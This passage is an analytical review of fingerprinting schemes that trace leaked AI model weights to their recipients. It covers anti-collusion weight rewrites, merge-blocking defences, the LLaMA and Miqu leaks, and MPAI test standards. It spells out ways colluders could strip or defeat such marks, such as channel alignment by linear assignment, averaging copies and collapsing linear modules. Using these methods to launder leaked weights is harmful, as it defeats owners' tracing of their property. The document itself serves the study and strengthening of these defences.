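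The greater problem is usually that testing reveals the trigger. Once a trigger has reached a service, the operator can block it, answer it with another model or train the stolen model to give random answers. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that attackers may share the questions and answers they discover, so that others can remove them too. The paper on the scalable scheme therefore advises owners to assume, in the worst case, that a question-and-answer pair becomes public and useless after one test.

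With shared triggers, this loss affects all recipients, including those who have leaked nothing. One investigation with 2,048 questions uses up the whole set, or about 500 pairs in every copy. An owner who expects several leaks must write separate reserve sets from the start. Each copy has room for about 16 sets if it holds 8,192 pairs, the largest number for which the designers report over 60% survival after fine-tuning. An owner could make the sets last longer by stopping at the first conclusive score, as the classifier schemes do. This would require a new threshold for language models, because the proof assumes that the owner asks all M questions before accusing anyone.

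## Copies built so that comparing or averaging them fails

A tracing code helps an owner only after colluders have leaked a combined copy that the owner can read. The owner can instead try to prevent collusion by making copies that work normally on their own but produce a useless model when combined. Fei and colleagues chose prevention for their image generators because the fingerprints in such models may hold too few bits for a tracing code, and because a code doesn't stop colluders from using the combined model. With prevention, the owner doesn't need to investigate or get access to the leaked file, but the method works only as long as colluders can't undo whatever makes their copies incompatible.

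### One function, many arrangements of weights

To defend against collusion, the owner rewrites the marked module in each copy before sending it out, using a random channel order, scaling factors and signs chosen separately for each recipient. Fei and colleagues call this the anti-collusion transformation. A single leaker can also use function-preserving rewrites like these to scramble a mark.

In the module, a bank of filters turns the input into 128 channels, the payload's scale and shift adjust each channel, and a second bank of filters mixes the channels into the output. Two channels with no scale or shift are enough to show the effect. In copy A, channel 1 multiplies the input by 3 and has an output weight of 2, while channel 2 multiplies the input by 1 and has an output weight of −1. An input of 1 therefore gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The table shows three rewrites of copy A and what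 happens when colluders average each with copy A.

| Copy | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output | Output when averaged with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 2, −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Channels swapped | 1, 3 | −1, 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Signs of channel 1 flipped | −3, 1 | −2, −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Channel 1 scaled by 2 | 6, 1 | 1, −1 | 5 | 5.75 |

Every rewritten copy still gives 5, because the output depends only on the product of each channel's incoming and outgoing weights. But colluders average the incoming and outgoing weights separately, and the product of those averages usually differs from the product in each copy. If the copies differ by a swap, the colluders average weights from unrelated channels. If they differ by a sign flip, channel 1's weights average to zero. Scaling by 2 does little harm, but scaling by 10 would make channel 1 contribute about three times what it should.

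In the full module, these changes affect almost every channel. If two copies have random channel orders, on average only one of the 128 channels is in the same place in both. The owner also flips the signs of a channel's incoming and outgoing weights independently and corrects for this in the channel's scale. Averaging two copies preserves a channel only if both sets of weights have the same signs in the two copies, so the sign flips alone would zero out about three quarters of the channels.

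Fei and colleagues averaged pairs of copies of Stable Diffusion 2. Without the transformation, the averaged model had an image error (FID) of 23.6, about the same as a single copy. With it, the FID was 79.5, and even a 10% share of a second copy severely damaged the pictures.

Adding more colluders didn't help the attack. Fei and colleagues measured this with PSNR, which expresses in decibels how closely one picture matches another. For each of three earlier schemes, averages of ten marked copies reached 30 to 31 dB, a typical error of about 3% of the full range of brightness. Averages of ten transformed copies reached only 11.4 dB, an error of about 27%. Each of the three rewrites also worked alone, raising the FID of a two-copy average on ImageNet to between 62 and 76, compared with about 25 for a single copy.

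The three other ways of combining copies that Fei and colleagues tried gave even worse pictures, with a PSNR between 5.2 and 6.2 dB. One of these, the power mean, is weak evidence for the defence. Its published formula takes the square root of the average of the two squared weights, which makes every negative weight positive and would ruin undefended copies too. The other two methods choose each weight at random or take whichever is larger in magnitude. Both would leave the shared weights of undefended copies unchanged, so their failure is stronger evidence for the defence.

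Colluders who averaged two copies were about as hard to trace with the transformation as without it, with bit accuracy of about 76% and 75% respectively. If colluders found a way to make their copies compatible again, they would have a working model and a payload too damaged to trace. An owner could guard against this by also taking the payloads from a tracing code. The two defences should not interfere, because the transformation leaves each copy's outputs unchanged, but Fei and colleagues leave tests with such codes to future work.

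Instead of combining weights, colluders who sell pictures rather than the model could run two decoders on the same internal representation and average the resulting pictures, which the transformation can't prevent.

Fei and colleagues found that the defence makes picture quality much more sensitive to small changes in the module's weights. This helps against colluders but could cause problems for an honest customer who compresses the model.

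### Counting keys and matching channels

Fei and colleagues argue that colluders cannot realistically make the copies compatible again. They assume that the colluders know the method but not the random seeds behind each copy's rewrites. Two copies with C channels can differ by any of C! channel orders and 2^(2C) patterns of signs, so the number of possibilities is at least

C! · 2^(2C)

For 128 channels, this is about 4 × 10²⁹², even without the scaling factors. Fei and colleagues conclude that aligning two copies takes at least this order of work.

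A large number of possible keys does not by itself stop colluders, because they can check part of a guess without knowing the rest. A shuffled pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but anyone can sort it in a few minutes because each card is recognisable. The module's channels are recognisable too. The payload changes only the scales and shifts, so all copies have the same filters before the rewrite. Reordering moves a filter without changing it, while scaling and sign flips multiply all its weights by the same number, which keeps their proportions.

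According to the paper's equations, each filter has 128 weights. A filter and its rewritten counterpart would have a cosine similarity of 1 or −1, while for two unrelated random filters it would typically be within about 0.09 of zero. Comparing every filter in one copy with every filter in the other takes only 16,384 comparisons. (The paper also gives the module's size as 4C parameters, which doesn't fit these equations. They imply two matrices of C × C weights.)

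Finding the best overall pairing from a table of similarities is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of channels. The key count, though correct, therefore does not prove that alignment is hard.

Researchers had already aligned independently trained networks, which may have no exact match. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three algorithms that reorder the units of one network to match another before merging the two. They aligned two independently trained classifiers of CIFAR-10 images so well that averaging the weights in any proportion did not hurt performance. The paper also found cases where alignment can't achieve this. Fingerprinted copies are a more favourable case because they come from one network, so an almost perfect alignment must exist.

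Larger coalitions would not make alignment much harder. To merge many networks, Git Re-Basin aligns each one with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticises this method because the average may be a poor network, and proposes merging the networks in pairs instead. Colluders could avoid the problem by aligning all their copies with one of them.

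The module also has a more basic weakness. It has no non-linear step between its two banks of filters, so it amounts to one matrix and one shift, which are the same however the owner arranges the channels. In the two-channel example, the matrix is the number 5 in every copy, so the average is also 5. If colluders combined their modules in this form, they would get the same model as if the owner had never applied the transformation, and they wouldn't need to match any channels.

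This follows from the published equations, but Fei and colleagues report no test of it or of channel matching. An owner could remove the weakness by adding a non-linear step between the two banks, which would leave channel matching as the main threat. If the owner used the most common non-linear step, which turns negative values into zero, they would have to drop the sign flips because the flips would change the output.

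Fei and colleagues use the recipient's user ID as the random seed for each channel order, but their security argument assumes that colluders don't know the seeds. If the ID is an ordinary account number, each colluder knows their own seed. A secret random seed would solve this.

### Alignment tests on models built to resist merging

The closest thing to a test of alignment comes from work on a related problem, preventing model merging. People often merge several public models that other developers fine-tuned from the same base model, to get one model with all their skills. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) proposed what they describe as the first defence against this, which reorders the units in some layers and rescales the attention weights. They choose the order that puts the weights as far as possible from the base model by solving a linear assignment problem, the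 same kind of problem that an attacker solves to undo the reordering.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, tried to undo several defences of this kind using only the protected model and its public base model. The changes from fine-tuning were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the weights, so the protected model was almost a rearranged base model. They used linear assignment to restore the order of the units. For the attention weights, they calculated the matrix that brought the protected weights closest to the base model's.

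The table shows the merged models' accuracy on the protected model's task, averaged over eight image-classification tasks. Merging without any defence gave 67.2%.

| Defence | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy after alignment and merging |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: reordering and scaling | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| The same, with random dropout of weights | 5.5% | 65.0% |
| MergeLock: multiplication by invertible matrices | 5.1% | 66.4% |
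| MergeBarrier: rotations and approximated activation functions | 29.3% | 60.8% |

Alignment almost completely defeated three of the defences, including the version with random dropout, which Wei and colleagues had added to make their method more robust against informed attackers. MergeBarrier lost less of its effect, perhaps because realigning the weights does not restore the original activation functions, but it was the least effective at preventing merging even before alignment.

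Guo and colleagues also prove that their method recovers a reordering exactly if fine-tuning moved the weights by less than half the distance between the base model and its nearest reordering. The filters in Fei and colleagues' scheme have not moved relative to one another, apart from the rewrites. The added module may have no public original, but one colluder's copy can serve as the reference for another's. Guo and colleagues did not test fingerprinted copies, but their results make it unlikely that matching 128 channels would be a serious obstacle.

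The best defense available is to make the copies differ in more than the arrangement of their weights. Guo and colleagues propose one such method, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning, which pushes a model's attention weights away from those of the base model during training. They report that it defeats their own attack with negligible loss of performance.

This would not protect fingerprinted copies directly, because colluders can align their copies with one another instead of with the base model. The owner would have to push the copies away from each other, which probably means training each one separately. Fei and colleagues' scheme would then lose its main advantage, making new copies without training.

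A defender can also disturb the weights instead of rearranging them. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) describes one such defence, MergeGuard, which withstood two attacks by its own designers. In one, the attacker subtracted a fraction of the protected model's weights from the merged model, which partly removed the disturbance but also removed the skill the attacker wanted. Two attacks are too few to show how well MergeGuard would hold up against attackers who can keep trying.

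### Noise that hides the marked positions

Colluders can also compare their copies to find the mark, then damage only the marked weights. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* describes a defence against this. The scheme marks 50 rows in the token embedding table and chooses different rows for each recipient. If the copies were otherwise identical, subtracting one from another would leave zeros in all but about 100 rows and expose both marks. The owner therefore adds different noise to the unmarked rows of each copy, because identical noise would cancel in the subtraction.

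To add the noise, the owner applies a rotation to each row, which mixes its entries without changing its length. The owner then replaces some of the entries with σ or −σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the embedding weights, and reverses the rotation, which spreads the change over the whole row. The row's length stays about the same because the replaced entries were typically around σ in size. On Llama 3, the average score over ten benchmarks was 65.6% before marking and between 65.6% and 66.1% with the marks and noise.

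If the noise works as intended, colluders have to disturb the entire table instead of 100 rows. But the noise has to resemble the marks closely, or colluders could still identify the marked rows statistically by the size or pattern of their changes. The noise also can't stop a leaker from restoring a public base model's embeddings.

The designers tested collusion by averaging up to eight copies and then trying to read each colluder's mark. They counted how many of the colluder's positions ranked in the top half, where about half would be expected for an innocent recipient. They report detecting all eight colluders with one setting for Llama 3, but fewer with other settings.

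An accusation requires stronger evidence than detectability in this sense. With 1,000 recipients and a one in 1,000 risk of accusing anyone falsely, at least 42 of the 50 positions would have to rank in the top half, assuming the positions are independent. The test also provides little evidence about the noise itself, because it measures whether the marks survive averaging, and the reported experiments don't include colluders who compare their copies to find the marked rows.

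### Branches that fit only their own copy

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, build copies from interchangeable parts and then make those parts incompatible between recipients. They add several parallel LoRA corrections, called branches, to a model. The owner trains two versions of each branch, a plain one and a marked one that gives an unusual answer to a secret trigger. Each bit of a recipient's payload determines which version of a branch their copy contains, marked for 1 and plain for 0. A small routing network sends each trigger to its own branch, so the owner can read the payload from the model's answers.

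Making another copy takes 4.43 milliseconds. In the main test, with ten-bit payloads and 1,000 copies, the owner read every bit correctly for image classifiers, an image generator and two language models.

Without further protection, colluders could compare their copies to see which branches differ, and exchange them to change individual bits of the payload. The owner therefore draws a random matrix Ψ for each recipient, adds it to the base weights W₀ and subtracts it from the correction ΔW:

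W = (W₀ + Ψ) + (ΔW − Ψ)

Suppose a base weight is 0.50 and recipient A's correction is 0.02. With Ψ = 0.30, A's copy stores 0.80 and −0.28, which add up to 0.52. Recipient B has a correction of 0.03 and Ψ = −0.40, so B's copy stores 0.10 and 0.43, which add up to 0.53. If the colluders replace the −0.28 in A's copy with B's 0.43, the weight becomes 0.80 + 0.43 = 1.23, more than twice what it should be.

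To test this defence, Zhang and colleagues replaced between one and five branches in one copy with those from another. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 50% for an image classifier with 100 classes, and from 71.5% to 30.1% for a small language model answering multiple-choice science questions. The image generator's PSNR fell from 38.3 to 10.9 dB. Removing the branches entirely did more damage, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 1%, which is no better than guessing. A classifier that is still right half the time might recover with further training, but the collusion test did not include any.

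Averaging complete copies gives the average of their working weights, because each random matrix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels. In the example, the two base weights average to 0.45 and the two corrections to 0.075. Their sum is 0.525, exactly halfway between the two working weights. Fei and colleagues' rewrites disrupt averaging because the model multiplies the altered weights together, whereas in this scheme it only adds them.

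According to the formula, this protection does nothing against plain averaging, which Zhang and colleagues don't report testing. They also don't explain how the branches can store a full random matrix when they are products of small matrices. A more complicated arrangement might make the average less usable.

If the averaged model does work, the owner depends on partly marked branches still responding clearly to their triggers. With a ten-bit payload, the 1,000 copies in the main test use nearly all of the 1,022 payloads available, so a single wrong bit would almost always produce the payload of an innocent recipient. With 28 bits, the longest payload that Zhang and colleagues tested, 1,000 recipients would use only about one payload in 268,000, so a payload with one wrong bit would rarely match another recipient's exactly.

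## What actual leaks of model weights show

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which payload each copy contained and how an attacker had changed the copy, but outsiders rarely know either when a real model leaks. Little public information exists about such leaks. The two best-documented are those of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model known as Miqu in 2024. The press reported some kind of identifying mark in both cases, but neither company has publicly mentioned reading a fingerprint from the leaked weights.

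### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, an anonymous user posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day. People soon suspected the model came from the French company Mistral, because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models.

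Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this a few days later. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports the same statement and adds that Mistral apparently did not plan to have the file removed. Instead, Mensch commented on the upload that the poster "might consider attribution".

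Mensch mentioned a source and a mark, but he did not say that Mistral used the mark to find the source. With only a few customers, Mistral may not have needed the mark. Perhaps only one customer had that version, or somebody confessed. "Watermarked" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a fingerprint or an owner's watermark, which could not have distinguished one customer from another.

In the public discussion of Mensch's comment, *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had given some partners a quantised version. Neither offered evidence, but the reply fits Mensch's wording. If the reply is correct, the quantisation was not an attempt to remove the mark, and the case adds nothing to the laboratory evidence that many marks survive quantisation. Other users later converted the file to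 different formats, but Mistral could still examine the original upload.

The leak does suggest that extensively retraining a public model can help hide a fingerprint. Several fingerprinting schemes are vulnerable to a leaker who has the original weights, and anybody can download Llama 2. But subtracting Llama 2's weights from Miqu's would leave any fingerprint mixed with all the changes from Mistral's training. To isolate the fingerprint, the leaker would probably need the retrained model without a fingerprint or another customer's copy.

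### LLaMA

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 for download by approved researchers (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). Meta approved them case by case, according to CyberScoop. About a week later, somebody shared the model on 4chan as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

The leaker seems to have mistakenly included their own download link in the torrent. In *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge*, shawwn (2023) recalls finding a working download link among the torrent's files. He believed Meta had sent it to the leaker. He publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He thought Meta had probably generated a separate link for each approved person and could find the leaker by checking its list. His guess is plausible, but he had not seen Meta's records.

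Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* claims that the leaker left a unique identifier "in the leaked model", and that Meta had put it there to track down leakers. The article gives no source for this, and the identifier may have been the download link. Such a link would be a delivery record rather than a fingerprint, because the leaker could have deleted it without changing any weights.

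A fingerprint identifies the recipient the owner assigned a copy to, but other people may have had access to that copy or to the recipient's account. If Meta had put a different fingerprint in the copy behind each link, everybody who used the leaker's link would have received the leaker's fingerprint.

None of these accounts includes the name of a recipient whom Meta traced as the leaker. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta also filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The requests could slow the spread of the files but did not publicly identify the leaker. Meta may have found the leaker and handled the matter privately.

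### A successful tracing from the film industry

A film piracy case from 2004 shows what it takes to get from a mark to a conviction. Film studios send copies of new films, called "screeners", to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who vote for the Oscars. That season, the studios put an identifying mark on every screener tape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Movie Pirate Arrested*. In early January, Warner Bros. told the FBI that people could download *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River* online.

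According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004), investigators analysed the films on the internet and found a digital watermark that identified the individual tape. The studios' records then showed who had received that tape. The department said in a later release that the marks in seven films all led to the actor Carmine Caridi.

The seven marks supported one another. If each reading had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly pointing to Caridi, and the errors were independent, the chance of all seven doing so would be 1 in 10²¹. A model developer with a single leaked file doesn't have this advantage. But even seven readings would not protect against an error that affects them all, such as a mailing list that assigns one member's tapes to another.

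The marks also identified only the tapes' recipient. Caridi admitted sending his screeners to Russell Sprague, an acquaintance in Illinois. According to an FBI affidavit described in Backstage's *FBI Arrests Man in Oscar Screener Case*, he had sent Sprague up to 60 a year for at least three years, and Sprague had supplied the shipping boxes. On 22 January, FBI agents searched Sprague's home and found hundreds of screeners and equipment for copying them. In April, Sprague pleaded guilty to one count of criminal copyright infringement involving more than 200 screeners (U.S. Department of Justice, 2004).

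The studios could also act against Caridi. He had signed an agreement not to circulate the films, according to Pinsent Masons' *Actor fined for Oscars piracy*. Warner Bros. sued him, and the Academy expelled him. A company that gives customers model weights would similarly need a contract that makes each customer responsible for its copy, especially if the company can't tell which of the customer's employees leaked the file.

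The case is weaker evidence about deliberate removal. Fox News' *FBI Arrests Internet Movie Pirate* reports that many of the seized copies no longer had the Academy's "encryption code". That code may not have been the watermark, which investigators could still read in the films posted online. The accounts also don't describe anyone combining several recipients' copies of the same film to hide their source. The watermark survived the conversion from tape to digital file, but the case does not show whether it would have survived an attack by people who understood how it worked.

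### Why silence proves little

A lack of publicly traced model leaks could mean that leakers remove fingerprints, that owners cannot read them or that few owners use them. Owners may also trace leaks and keep the results private. An owner who describes how they read a fingerprint tells future leakers that the copies contain fingerprints, and may reveal where to look for them. Publishing secret questions as evidence would make them useless for tracing later leaks. A company may also prefer to settle privately with a valuable customer rather than announce that it lost control of a model.

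An owner who cannot read the fingerprint in a leaked copy has even less reason to disclose that failure. If the leaker removed the fingerprint completely, outsiders cannot distinguish the file from one that never had a fingerprint. There may be no public file to examine if the leaker uses the model privately.

A lack of announcements is weak evidence about whether the fingerprints in leaked copies are readable. Suppose that five fingerprinted copies leak and that owners announce one in ten successful tracings. The chance of no announcement is then 59% (0.9⁵) if every fingerprint is readable, 77% if half are, and 100% if none are. The inputs are invented, but many other choices would lead to a similar conclusion when leaks are few and owners are reluctant to announce tracings.

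A company's announcement that its copies contain marks can also be weak evidence that it can read them, because the announcement may deter customers from leaking copies even if it can't. Mensch's remark could have deterred leaks without revealing what the mark contained. The cases that become public may also involve unusually careless leakers, like the one who left a download link in the LLaMA torrent.

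### What a standard test covers

Since real leaks provide so little evidence, controlled tests matter more. MPAI, a non-profit standards organisation, published a common method for such tests in *Neural Network Traceability* (2025). The engineering association IEEE (2026) has adopted the first version of the specification as a standard. MPAI uses "fingerprinting" for passive measurement and "watermarking" for any mark that an owner adds, so its watermark tests apply to fingerprints in the sense used here. The specification's listed uses include identifying a model's customer.

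The tester starts with M unmarked networks and D payloads, and makes a marked copy of every network with every payload. The tester then changes all the marked and unmarked networks in the same way and tries to read the marks. The specification lists seven kinds of change:

| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Random noise in one or more layers | 10% to 30% of the spread of the layer's weights |
| Removing the smallest weights | 1% to 90%, or up to 99.99% in a single layer |
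| Removing random weights | 1% to 10% |
| Quantisation | 32 to 2 bits per weight |
| Further training | Up to half as many passes as the original training |
| Training a new network on the marked network's answers | 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples |
| Writing further marks over the first | Two to four marks |

The tester counts missed marks and false detections, and measures the share of payload symbols that are read incorrectly. Separate tests measure how much the mark affects the network's ordinary performance, and how much time and memory writing and reading the mark take.

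MPAI's rule for reporting false detections can be misleading because it divides their number by the total number of networks tested, including the marked ones. With ten original networks and 99 payloads, there are 990 marked networks and ten unmarked ones. A detector that wrongly finds a mark in all ten unmarked networks would have a reported false detection rate of only 1%. The test also counts a false detection only when the detector finds a mark in an unmarked network, so it does not measure how often an owner would mistake one recipient's payload for another's, which is the error that leads to a false accusation.

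MPAI's *Neural Network Watermarking* (2026) applies the organisation's method to three marking techniques, using small image models. With the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, all the bits remained readable after ten more passes of training, and even after pruning removed 90% of the weights, by which point the classifiers were ruined. A trigger-based mark was less robust. In one small classifier, noise at 10% of the weights' spread left 77% of the triggers working and increased the classification error by 13% of its previous value.

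MPAI concludes that all three kinds of mark remain readable until the model's performance drops, but its results do not cover every attack on the list. MPAI says in the specification that it tested all three techniques against overwriting, although it gives figures for only one, which is not the scheme of Uchida and colleagues. Wang and Kerschbaum had used overwriting against that scheme in 2019.

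Neither specification covers collusion. The tester changes each copy separately and never combines two, so a scheme could pass every test and still fail to identify either of two customers who average their copies. Adding a collusion test would take little extra work, because the method already produces D differently marked copies of each network. With ten payloads, the tester could average 45 pairs of copies for each network and check whether the owner would accuse a contributor, an innocent recipient or nobody.
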